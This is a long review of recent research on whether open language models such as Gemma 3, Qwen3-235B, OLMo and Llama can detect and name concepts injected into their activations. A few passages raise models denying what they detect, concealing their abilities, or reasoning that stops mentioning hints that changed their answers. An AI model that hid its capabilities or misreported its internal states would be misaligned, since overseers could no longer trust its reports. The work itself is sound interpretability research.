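The poetic question combined with the history of human psychology gives the best result. Even the worst of the 24 combinations gives 0.52 bits, which neither noise nor a yes-bias would produce, so the cache retains something specific to the concept in every combination.

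At 1.05 bits of information, the readout's accuracy varies widely by concept. It identifies programming 99.7% of the time, truth 95.6%, love 39%, and cats and bread less than 0.5%. The average across all nine concepts is about 30%, compared with 11% by chance. Programming and truth are also the most common wrong answers, and together they make up three quarters of all the readout's answers. The model's specialization in programming may be relevant.

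The measure is generous in two ways. A readout scores higher for responding differently to different concepts, even when it gives them the wrong labels. The researchers also remove the "no injection" option, so the model could have scored well even if it gave that option most of its probability.

### The signal fades in the last layers

The injection ends at layer 42, but the logit lens shows the probability of "yes" beginning to rise only around layer 48. It peaks between layers 58 and 62, where it can approach 100% on injected trials, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept rises and falls similarly, peaking at layers 61 and 62. Researchers have since found the same late drop of "yes" in two much larger open models. A "no" from a small model is therefore weak evidence that nothing inside it responded to the injection.

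At layer 60, only the gap in the probability of "yes" between injected and ordinary runs is evidence of detection, because that probability rises somewhat even without an injection. vgel found two separate rises. The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with the long prompt and a strong injection. The second came later and appeared in every run, though it was smaller in the run with no injection. vgel also warns that the logit lens can mislead, since it decodes an unfinished computation as if it were the final answer.

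The paper suggests three possible reasons why the detection signal at layer 60 fades in the last layers. Post-training may have taught the model to deny detecting anything, text in which an AI detects such things may be rare in the original training data, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the last layers fall back on a cautious "no". The team tested none of these, so it hasn't shown that training makes the model lie about what it detected at layer 60. Explanations based on denial don't easily account for the list experiment, where information about the concept also fades in the last layers, even though the answer is a number and the researchers removed the option of denying an injection. Some of the fading may have nothing to do with introspection.

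vgel's search for better injection layers turned up another puzzle. Injecting at layers 18 to 33 raised "yes" to 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread", with no change on the control questions. vgel had chosen those layers to suit "cat", but not "bread". Yet the same injection no longer made the model talk about cats when asked what it was thinking about, which it had done readily with layers 21 to 42. Whatever raises "yes" evidently doesn't need an injection strong enough to change the subject of conversation.

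### Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B

The team ran all 24 combinations on two larger 80-layer models, again injecting in the middle third. Both showed some detection and the same late fading, but responded to the prompts quite differently.

| Model | Accurate description, no document | Accurate description, document on introspection | Most information about the concept, any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
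| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% | 1.66 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% | 0.92 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% | 1.19 bits |

The first two columns of figures are balanced accuracy. Llama does well on the plain question, where the 32B model fails, but does badly when given the document. With the document, it answers yes 97% of the time when there is no injection, and its balanced accuracy of 38% implies that injection lowers this rate to about 73%. Qwen2.5-72B does well only with a document, but any of the documents works, including the one about gardening. With a document and the accurate description, its accuracy ranges from 79% to 94%. Its best score, 96.6%, came from combining the false description with the poetic text.

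This makes the effect of the introspection document look like a peculiarity of one model. It also helps explain a conflicting result from Singh and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in their version of the test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that, without the document, the model is barely above chance in their test too. A negative result from a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model. Equally, anyone who tries 24 prompts and reports only the best result will overstate what a model can do.

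### A lasting trace or a recognised state

In the 32B model, prompts that raise the probability of "yes" on injected trials also tend to yield more information about the concept (the correlation is 0.68). The team at first took this as a sign that one ability serves both tasks. But the correlation is only 0.23 in Llama and 0.19 in Qwen2.5-72B, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Also, the concept is easiest to recover from the 32B model with a poetic prompt, yet detection is at chance with that prompt.

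Lederman and Mahowald argue that the list experiment shows only that the effects of an injection last, which they find striking, and not that the model recognises those effects as a state of its own. If the cache still holds a trace of "love", the trace could make the entry for "love" stand out when the model reads the list. The model would then pick the number beside it, as it might after a conversation about weddings. Nothing in that process would represent that someone had planted the concept.

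Kulveit and colleagues accept this limit in the revised paper. They still use the word "introspection", but offer "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for what they measure. They write that none of their results requires a process that monitors the model's own states. They acknowledge that the results might need only a signal that something about the earlier text was unusual, which would make "yes" more likely, and a lasting trace of the concept, which would guide the choice from the list.

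The 32B model seems to retain information about an injection after it ends, and under some prompts this information seems to affect its answer about the injection much more than its answers to unrelated questions. The team hasn't run Singh and colleagues' comparison with manipulated text, so it is unknown whether the model would respond in the same way to a prompt that is merely peculiar. The team also doubts that failing this comparison would be decisive. Manipulated text changes a model's internal states too, so a model might have access to the change and be wrong only about where it came from.

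## Gemma 3 27B, OLMo 3.1 32B and the effect of post-training

The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used ten and nine concepts respectively. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, published in March 2026, covers 500. It also compares snapshots of one model from successive stages of training to find out when the ability appears. Uzay Macar and Li Yang led the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Lindsey was one of their advisers, so the study isn't independent of the person who devised the test.

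### Gemma on 500 concepts

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, which did best among the open models of similar size that the team had tried. The researchers took Lindsey's 50 concepts, added 450 more, and built the vectors his way. They ran 100 injected trials per concept with his prompt, sampled the answers at temperature 1, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade them. They injected at layer 37 of 62 at a strength of 4, because that combination gave the highest detect-and-name rate. (Gemma's raw vectors have an average length of 4,664, so this 4 isn't comparable with the 4 in the Llama study.)

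Gemma reported an injected thought on about 39% of injected trials and on none of the control trials. It detected some concepts every time and others never. When "garlic" was injected, Gemma wrote in one answer that it could "practically smell it", the kind of embellishment Lindsey had warned about in Claude.

Claude's 20% counts only trials in which it also named the concept, so it isn't comparable with Gemma's 39% detection rate. When Gemma said yes, it named the right concept between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on how detectable the concept was. That puts its detect-and-name rate at roughly 18% to 25%, which seems to be about the same as that of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The comparison is only approximate because the graders and most of the concepts were different.

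The false positive rate of zero does not hold for every trial number. The control trials differed only in the trial number in the prompt, which ran from 1 to 10, and in random sampling. Macar and colleagues found that some numbers outside that range trigger false reports. When the prompt contains "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claims to detect a thought about apples, although no concept has been injected.

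### Seven prompts and six dialogue formats

The team tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. Lindsey's wording and a more sceptical one both gave moderate detection and no false positives, and detection was higher in Qwen, the much larger model. Detection also persisted when the prompt removed the incentive to invent a thought, for example by letting the model talk about any concept it liked or by penalising it for mentioning one. So the models probably weren't claiming detection as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, which agrees with Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1.

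Two of the seven versions, labelled "hints" and "unprompted", explained less about the experiment. They lowered detection in both models and raised false positives, as dropping the explanation had done with Opus 4.1.

The researchers used six dialogue formats to test whether Gemma can detect injected concepts only when it answers as an assistant. Detection was highest in the normal chat format. It fell, but stayed above zero with no false positives, when they swapped the roles of user and model, broke the formatting, or left out the role labels. When they rewrote the exchange as a conversation between Alice and Bob, or as a story, Gemma began to report injected thoughts when there were none. Perhaps it was then writing fiction, and a character in a story about scientists who implant thoughts would be expected to notice one.

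The paper's abstract is too generous in reporting 0% false positives "across diverse prompts", since two of the seven prompts and two of the six formats produced false positives. The claim holds for prompts that explain the experiment and address Gemma in roughly its usual format.

### A second group tests the same layer

In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues at the University of Southern California also injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37. They wanted to know whether models that accept images confuse injected concepts with things they see. In the simplest version of their test, Gemma gets a plain grey image and fills in three fields: what it sees, whether somebody has injected a thought, and what the thought is.

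Across 150 concrete concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 44.7% of trials, and in 34.7% it also named the concept without listing it as something it saw. It falsely reported an injection in 3 of 972 control trials. The researchers used only 50 of the concepts to choose the layer and strength. The other 100 gave almost the same rates, so picking the best setting can't have inflated the result much.

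They also checked whether injection biases Gemma towards "yes". With the same kind of injection, Gemma never switched to "yes" on 100 factual questions whose correct answer is no. Godet would object that the injection could have shifted the logits without changing any answers. But random vectors of the same length produced no reports in 150 trials, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any large enough disturbance pushes a model towards "yes", as it seemed to in Mistral.

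Macar and colleagues had tested for the yes-bias in a different way. If detectable vectors simply pointed along a single direction in the model that means "yes", injecting a vector and injecting its exact opposite couldn't both produce a yes. For 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, the team injected the direction from one concept to the other, and also its opposite. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of poorly detected concepts. This is evidence against a single "yes" direction but not against Godet's explanation, because noise would make "yes" more likely whichever way the vector pointed. The random vectors are therefore the more useful control here.

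The injection also did not simply force Gemma to say the concept's word. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the injection the same and found that Gemma gave the injected word 31.3% of the time when asked about injected thoughts, but only 3.3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the vector made Gemma say the word regardless of the question, the two rates should have been similar.

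Their results give much less support to the claim that detection is robust to wording. Their best prompt includes a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the rate of correct naming fell from 34.7% to 10%. It fell to zero when they asked about the injection before asking about the image, and also when they used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt. None of these wordings produced a false report in 62 control trials. In this set-up, Gemma seems fairly dependable at not reporting an injection when there hasn't been one, but it doesn't dependably report the injections that do occur.

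Gemma may also be responding to something broader than an injection. Singh and colleagues tested whether it could tell injections from manipulated prompts, which tell the model it is obsessed with a concept. Gemma largely reproduced Claude's pattern when it could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but it failed to separate injections from manipulated prompts when it could choose either. For this three-option test they injected at layer 2, the best-scoring of the seven layers they tried. They didn't try layer 37, where Gemma's detection is known to be strong, so Gemma might do better there.

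### The base model says yes just as often

Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B answers yes on about 40% of injected trials, almost exactly the same rate as after post-training. But the base model also answers yes on 42% of control trials, so it isn't detecting anything.

On these figures, post-training eliminated Gemma's yes answers on trials without an injection but didn't make it say yes more often on trials with one. A base model continues a text in whatever way seems plausible. According to the prompt, half the trials contain an injected thought, so a yes rate of around 40% could be little more than a reasonable guess about how the transcript continues.

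Google hasn't released Gemma's intermediate stages, so Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has. There are four public snapshots:

1. The base model is the starting point.
2. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it two answers to the same request and trains it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
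4. Reinforcement learning finally rewards it on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The researchers used Lindsey's 50 concepts, mainly at layer 25 of 64 (39% of the depth) and a strength of 4. The base model and the fine-tuned snapshot both had many false positives and didn't distinguish injected trials from controls. After fine-tuning, the detection rate was 11.5 points below the false positive rate. After DPO, the false positive rate dropped to about zero, and the detection rate was 9.8 points above it.

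All four snapshots have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the change. Size also can't explain why the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 38 points in Gemma, which has 27 billion parameters, but by only about 10 in OLMo, which has 32 billion. Comparisons between small and large models are therefore hard to interpret unless the models have had similar post-training, which is usually not the case.

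### Which part of DPO matters?

The team trained OLMo's fine-tuned snapshot further in several ways, each time on the same 5,000 pairs of answers.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different method that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
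| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative value means that the model claims to notice an injected thought more often on control trials, which have no injection, than on injection trials. The model probably tends to answer yes whether or not a concept was injected, and the injection garbles some of those answers or takes them off topic. The grader counts garbled answers as failures, so it records fewer yeses on injection trials than on control trials, where the answers stay clear. A negative value therefore does not show that the model detects injections and then denies them.

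The models in the first and fourth rows saw the same preferred answers, so the difference between them shows that exposure to good answers isn't enough. The model has to learn from the contrast with a worse answer, and the shuffled and reversed runs show that it matters which answer is labelled as better. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't seem to be necessary first, since DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4.

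The subject matter of the pairs makes surprisingly little difference. They came from a general-purpose collection covering subjects such as maths, code, science and other languages. Leaving out any one subject still gave a gap of 8 to 14 points, and training on a single subject gave a gap of 3.8 to 14.9 points. Macar and colleagues conclude that any subject is sufficient. The evidence for this is weak for safety data, which gave the lowest figure, barely larger than its margin of error of 2.7 points.

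DPO has a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. With a stricter value, the gap for OLMo disappeared (−0.3). Even the best OLMo run detected and named only 7% of injected concepts. When the team applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best result was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the version that Google released. The researchers suppose that Google used further training stages or data that they couldn't reproduce. DPO can start the ability off, but the source of most of Gemma's performance is unknown.

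*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports a loosely parallel result in OLMo 2 32B, an older model from the same family. Berg and Kaiser injected a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states while the model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the vector off and let the model choose a zone. The injection barely affected the base model's choice and had only a small effect after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the effect appeared with DPO. Gemma 3 27B, which is very good at reporting injections, showed no robust effect in this test, so the two behaviours can't depend on exactly the same thing. The OLMo 2 result therefore doesn't establish that DPO generally strengthens the link between a model's earlier internal states and what it does later.

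### A default "no" and how to shift it

Macar and colleagues propose that Gemma contains features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning), mostly from layer 45 onwards, that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates a very large number of weaker features in the layers just after the injection, and together these suppress the "no" features. When the team held about 200 of the "no" features at the level they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

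Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, criticize this account because the features come from a separately trained approximation of Gemma's layers, which may not match what Gemma itself computes. They studied attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, in three smaller models. Small groups of heads influenced whether those models reported an injection, whereas no single head made a noticeable difference in Gemma. Both findings could be right, since the tasks differed as well as the models.

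If Gemma has a strong tendency to answer "no" by default, it may be able to report more injections than it ordinarily does. To test this, Macar and colleagues trained a bias vector, a list of 5,376 numbers added to the model's internal activations on every trial, injected or not. They trained it on 400 concepts. The target answer on injected trials was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word" followed by the concept, and on other trials it was a plain denial. On the remaining 100 concepts, the best version raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the detect-and-name rate by 54.7 points, without causing any false positives.

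The size of that increase is the best evidence that default answers understate what Gemma can do. The bias vector is identical on every trial, so it can't carry any information about whether a concept was injected, or which one. That information has to come from the rest of the model. The logit lens shows that the vector partly pushes the model towards "yes". If a constant push makes the model say yes on most injected trials but on no control trials, the two kinds of trial must already have been well separated inside the model, with many injected trials falling just short of a yes. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was similar, in that its detection showed only in its probabilities.

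However, a large gap could also appear if injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to every question. The result therefore depends on the separate evidence that Gemma has little yes-bias.

The vector also didn't improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. Its success rate at telling its own answers from answers that someone else had written into its turn fell from 36% to 16%. Its written reasoning became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answer, with the rate falling from 45% to 19% on one set of questions. Its answers were also about half as long. The training targets were short and confident, and Gemma seems to have learned that style along with the ability to report injections.

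Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found similar signs of a hidden ability. With the prompt that put the question about the injection first, Gemma answered "no" on every injection trial. The researchers then used half the concepts to compute a direction that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no", and added it at layer 45 while testing the other half. Gemma now reported 80% of injections and correctly named 38.7% of the concepts, with one false report on 12 neutral images. Under their standard prompt, however, adding the same direction produced false reports on 83% of control trials, so this method can reveal real detections or create false ones, depending on the prompt.

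Ordinary training can also shift the default. Macar and colleagues took five finished assistants with between 8 and 32 billion parameters and trained each on about 1,000 further preference pairs. In one set, the preferred answers said that the model has some functional counterpart to human inner states, and the rejected answers denied it. Training on this set improved detection in all five models, including the two smallest, Ministral 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that rewarded an emotional tone sharply increased false positives, and pairs that rewarded tentative phrasing had no effect. The improvement evidently came from removing a habit of denial, since none of these pairs taught the models to detect injections, which later studies have done with small models. More generally, training models to refuse requests also seems to suppress their reports of injected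 thoughts.

### What the researchers leave open

Macar and colleagues did most of their work on one model, which they chose partly because Google had published the tools for studying its features. They warn that more capable models, or models with different training, may behave differently. A language model graded the answers, and any bias in its grading would affect all the results. They also can't rule out that a model sometimes conceals its abilities or gives the answers the experimenter seems to want.

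The researchers describe concept injection as highly artificial and don't know whether the same mechanism is involved when a model reports on anything else about itself. The bias vector lowered scores on the other self-knowledge tests, which is a reason to doubt that it is. They also don't know why training a model to prefer one answer over another, on subjects like maths and code, should produce the ability to detect injected concepts.

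## Detection without correct naming in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B

Gemma 3 27B named the right concept in about half of its yes answers. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, answered yes more often, but it rarely named the right concept at the layers where it answered yes most. Its most common wrong answer was "apple". Lederman and Mahowald, who reported this in March 2026 and revised their paper in April, argue that such a model detects that something unusual has happened inside it without detecting what. They call this content-agnostic detection.

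### 821 concepts in two large models

Their experiments build on code that Neev Parikh published in November 2025 to reproduce Lindsey's test on open models. They used Lindsey's prompt and method for making the vectors, and followed Parikh's choice of injection strengths for Qwen. They added 771 common English nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, for a total of 821.

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest Llama that Meta has made openly available. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion per token, so its size is hard to compare with Llama's. The researchers ran each combination of concept, layer and strength once, for a total of 61,575 injected trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. They injected the vector from just before "Trial 1" until the end of the answer, as in Lindsey's version, and used Claude 3 Haiku to grade the answers.

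| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest rate of correct naming | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Each percentage is an average over several injection strengths and all 821 concepts, for a total of more than 3,000 trials per layer. Chance therefore has little effect on the peaks, unlike on the 20% result for Llama 3.1 8B.

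The control trials are much thinner. If a model's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in 30 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Qwen's actual false positive rate could be as high as about 9.5%. The same calculation for Llama's 50 trials gives 5.8%. Both limits are far below the peak detection rates but above the lowest ones in the table. Detection was above zero at every layer, as Lederman and Mahowald say, but the 3.6% at Qwen's layer 80 is not evidence of detection, because the false positive rate could be more than twice that. A rate near 9.5% is unlikely, though, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found no false positives in Qwen3-235B with three different prompts that explained the experiment.

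### Shares of coherent answers

All these rates leave out garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers, which Lindsey would count as failures. The Llama results cover only strengths 7 to 10, because only at those strengths were at least 5% of answers coherent at every layer and detection at least 25% at the best layer.

In the worst case the filter allows, only 5% of answers at a given layer and strength are coherent, so 41 of 821 trials would count. If 13 of those answers were yes, the detection rate would be 32%, but under Lindsey's rule it would be 1.6%, or 13 of all 821 trials. Qwen mostly stayed coherent at early and middle layers unless the injection was strong, so its peak at layer 30 is probably not inflated much. Llama needed higher strengths before it reported anything, and at those strengths its coherence dropped sharply at later layers, so its late-layer figures could be quite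 different under Lindsey's rule.

The second condition also slightly inflates Llama's 31.7% average, because it excludes every strength at which detection stayed below 25%.

The naming rates are also generous because the grader was told to be very lenient and to accept anything in the "same semantic neighborhood", such as "weather" for lightning. A model that always guessed "apple" would get credit for "fruit", and perhaps for "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", all of which are on the list. The 13.9% and 12.9% rates would probably be lower under Lindsey's stricter standard, even with the incoherent answers still excluded.

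### Another model, hands and a cow

Lederman and Mahowald began with the usual check for whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. They injected each model's ten best-detected concepts during 20 plain questions, most of which the model answers "no" without injection, for 15,000 trials per model. The rate of "yes" answers stayed below 3% on nearly all the questions that the model normally answers "no". The exceptions were whether snakes have eyelids (11.2% for Llama) and whether the model has a special interest in fruits (22.7% for Qwen).

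The researchers also used the logit lens, which can reveal the kind of hidden shift that worried Godet. On the control questions, injection mostly moved the models towards "no". On the detection question it moved them towards "yes", even in trials where they ended up denying the injection. That is a good answer to Godet for plain questions. (The size of the effect is uncertain. The main text says that the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without injection, while an appendix puts it at a million times or more.)

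Without injection, Qwen answered "yes" to two of the questions and Llama to one. With injection, Qwen answered "yes" about half the time on its two questions, and Llama 30% of the time on its one. This fits Godet's noise explanation better than the idea that injection pushes the models towards "yes". But the researchers asked each question only once without injection, so the baseline answers are uncertain.

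They then tried questions much closer to the detection question, and the results were worse. In one test, they injected a concept into Qwen or Llama and showed it a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI model whether it detects an injected thought. The transcript stops before the other model answers and contains no evidence of whether that model was injected. At many layers, the injected models said yes about the other model as often as they had about themselves, so their yes answers about themselves at those layers can't count as detection.

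At some early layers, the models said yes far more often in the ordinary test than in the transcript test. The first version of the paper took this gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states, but the revised version largely withdraws that argument. The transcript prompt is much longer than the ordinary one, so the researchers wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, for example by replacing "another AI model" with "yourself". Qwen rarely said yes to these either, so the gap was apparently due to length. They also wrote a short prompt about a second model called "Chat". Qwen said yes to it far more often than to the long transcript prompt, but often still less than to the ordinary question about itself. The researchers think this remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident than before because the result depends so much on wording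 and the prompt uses an unfamiliar speaker role.

Another set of controls avoids the problem of length by using prompts about as short as the original. In these prompts, the researcher claims to be able to give Qwen the feeling of having hands, the sense of touch, visual images or a view of the researcher's face. Like the original, they say that half the trials are controls. The researchers ran them with all 821 concepts at layers 20 to 30, about a fifth to a third of the model's depth, and at strengths 5 to 6. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel hands on 29% of coherent trials, and on 16.3% it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it always answered no to the question about the cow.

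None of these rates reached the detection rate, which was about 30% to 60% in this range. So the effect in Qwen holds up against the controls at layers 20 to 30 and strengths 5 to 6. It is doubtful elsewhere, and Llama was not tested with the full set of controls.

Even in the good range, 29% is high. Lederman and Mahowald think injection makes Qwen somewhat prone to accept strange claims about itself, especially plausible ones. An injected thought is more plausible than hands, since researchers can inject a thought into a language model but can't give it hands. With this explanation they concede most of what Godet's argument requires, because Qwen may start further from "yes" on the claim about hands. The logit measurements used to answer Godet on plain questions don't cover the questions about hands and the cow, so measuring those would be the obvious next step.

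### Apples

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 to 6, where the evidence for real detection is best, the share was above 85%. "Dog" came second overall, with 6%. "Apple" was also the most common of Llama's wrong guesses, but it made up only 21.3% of them. Gemma also claimed to detect apples when its prompt included "Trial 30".

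Qwen may guess "apple" under injection partly because "apple" is its standard example of a word. When asked to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But this depends heavily on phrasing, since "Pick a random word" lowers the probability to 2.4%, and with the detection prompt and no injection it never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. Llama also guesses apples under injection, though it gives "apple" a probability of only about 0.01% when asked to name a word. The researchers suggest that injection itself may make the word more likely. Qwen starts mentioning fruits when concepts such as "effect" and "statement" are injected, which is consistent with this suggestion.

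The other wrong guesses also look like defaults. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts, averaging 4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale, and more positive. Llama's were more concrete, more positive and more common than the injected words.

Lederman and Mahowald reason that a mechanism with access to the concept should produce near misses. A model that partly recognises "trumpet" should sometimes say "music", but these models said "apple". The grading undermines this argument because the grader had to count any guess related to the concept as correct, so near misses couldn't appear among the wrong answers.

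The low naming rates are better evidence against partial access to the concept. At layer 35, Qwen gave the right concept or a related one in only 6.1% of coherent answers. With partial access, it should have scored higher under such lenient grading. The evidence is weaker for Llama, which at layer 30 was right in roughly 41% of its yes answers (12.9 out of 31.7), not far below Gemma.

### Changing naming while detection stays put

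According to the content-agnostic hypothesis, a model names the concept correctly only because the injected vector pushes it towards that concept, and whatever made the model answer "yes" plays no part. If so, it should be possible to change detection without changing naming much, or the reverse. Three further experiments test this.

In the priming experiment, the researchers replaced the model's supplied reply to the introduction, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread.", which would make a human reader suspect tampering. Without injection, neither model ever claimed to detect anything, so they don't seem to base their reports on odd text of this kind. In a comparison from the first version of the paper, Qwen saw another model reply with an out-of-place word and judged 58% of the time that somebody had injected a thought into that model. Qwen can evidently infer injection from an odd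 reply, but it doesn't do so when the reply is its own.

When a concept was injected, priming raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35), and its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75). Llama's largest gains were much closer together, at 9.3 points in naming and 7.8 points in detection.

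Putting the answer in the prompt unsurprisingly helps a model give the answer. The result shows that naming can improve without an equal improvement in detection, but it doesn't show that detection is independent of content. The paper gives Qwen's detection rate without priming as 19.0% to 36.6% across layers 20 to 80 in this comparison, but the same condition reached 53.9% in the first experiment, a discrepancy that needs clearing up. I find it more striking that Qwen's rate of correct naming never exceeded 27%, even with the word in the prompt.

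In the next experiment, which used only Qwen, the researchers switched the vector off at the last token of the question, so that it no longer acted while the model wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed, but correct mentions of the concept fell steeply, especially at the middle and later layers, where they had been most frequent. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. If Qwen had recognised the concept while reading the question, it should still have been able to name it afterwards. The correct mentions apparently came mostly from the vector acting on the model as it wrote.

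The same concern applies to every study that keeps injecting the vector while the model answers, including Lindsey's. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected concept and then named it correctly in 20% of trials, but this doesn't establish that the detection and the naming had the same source, and Lindsey took no position on that.

The last experiment measured how far into Qwen's answer its guesses appeared. In the first version of the paper, which gives figures for layers 20 to 35, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names came later, after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen guesses "apple" by default unless the vector has had time to steer it toward another answer. After 43 words, Qwen could also have inferred the concept from its own text, which the vector had been influencing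 throughout.

When the trials were repeated to check how consistent the names were, Qwen3-235B named the concept correctly on every run in only nine of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. A model that could read the injected concept directly should have named it consistently in far more of them.

### How far the hypothesis reaches

The results for Qwen3-235B are consistent with one another. The evidence for Llama 3.1 405B is much weaker because the last two experiments didn't include it, its bias toward "apple" is milder, and priming barely separated naming from detection.

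Two results from other models count against the hypothesis. One is the list experiment that Kulveit and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It doesn't rule out the hypothesis, which allows for a lasting trace of the concept that could guide the model's choice from the list.

In Gemma 3 27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got the injected word far more often when they asked about injected thoughts than when they asked for the first word that came to mind. A general inclination to say the word doesn't easily explain this difference. Gemma may have some access to content that Qwen3-235B lacks, or a question about thoughts may make the inclination more likely to show. Nobody has run both the apple analysis and the first-word test on the same model.

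Lederman and Mahowald still call what remains introspection. They compare it with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human self-knowledge, in which people often make up plausible explanations of their behaviour after the fact. On this comparison, the "yes" comes from a real mechanism that registers an anomaly, while the "apple" is made up.

Singh and colleagues also question whether a model's "yes" shows introspection. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its reports would have a cause inside the model, but nobody would say that it monitors its own states. It also couldn't identify the injected concept, and the same seems to be true of Qwen. The dispute is therefore about what an anomaly detector must do to count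 as introspective. The four experiments don't settle this because they were designed to separate detection from naming.

### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher ran Lindsey's test on the same Llama model and found no successes in 400 injected trials and no false positives in 80 controls. The researcher, who reported the results in a LessWrong post titled *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, had expected a weaker version of Claude's result.

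The author injected two vectors, for "love" and for all caps, into Llama 3.1 405B at layer 84 of 126. This is two thirds of the way through the model, the depth where Claude Opus 4.1 had done best and where the author's trial runs on smaller models had looked cleanest. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but never mentioned the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept, but in strings of nonsense, with "caps" repeated dozens of times. For all caps, this change happened at a strength of about 11. The author tested more closely spaced strengths around that point and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but found no strength at which Llama named the concept and stayed coherent.

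| | Lederman and Mahowald (Llama) | The null result |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A yes for detection; a yes with the right or a related concept for naming | A yes and the right concept, given at once in a coherent answer |
| Rates are shares of | Coherent answers | All injected trials |
| Concepts | 821 nouns | "Love" and all caps |
| Layers | 20 to 90 | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths in the main results | 7 to 10 | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 |
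| Injected trials | 26,272 | 400, plus the follow-up searches |
| Outcome | Up to 31.7% detection and 12.9% naming | 0% |

Different success criteria explain part of the disagreement. If Llama had answered "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" on every trial, the detection rate would have been 100% by Lederman and Mahowald's criterion and zero by the post's. The post's zero should instead be compared with Lederman and Mahowald's naming rate of 12.9%, which would be lower under strict grading and with incoherent answers included.

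Most of the remaining difference is due to the layer. The 12.9% rate was measured at layer 30, and the post tested no layer below 70. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald measured a naming rate of 0.7% for Llama. If that rate applied to all 400 trials, the expected number of successes would be about three, with a 6% chance of none.

Even this overstates how many successes to expect, because of the injection strengths used in the post. Lederman and Mahowald dropped strength 11 because Llama's coherence collapsed almost completely at late layers, and strength 5 because detection was too low. If the two scales are comparable, only the post's 80 trials at strength 10 fall within the range they kept. At a success rate of 0.7%, 80 trials would produce no successes more than half the time, but at layer 30's rate of 12.9% they should have produced about ten.

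Injection strengths may not be comparable across layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that raw concept vectors in Gemma grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. If Llama's vectors grow similarly, strength 10 adds a much larger vector at layer 84 than at layer 30, although the residual stream it is added to also tends to grow.

The 400 trials also tested only two concepts, "love" and all caps, so they provide little evidence about others. Neither concept is among the 821, and in Gemma some concepts never produced a detection in 100 trials. The author acknowledges this limit and notes that the Llama experiments used a compressed version of the model that stores its parameters as 8-bit numbers, which might disturb its internal geometry.

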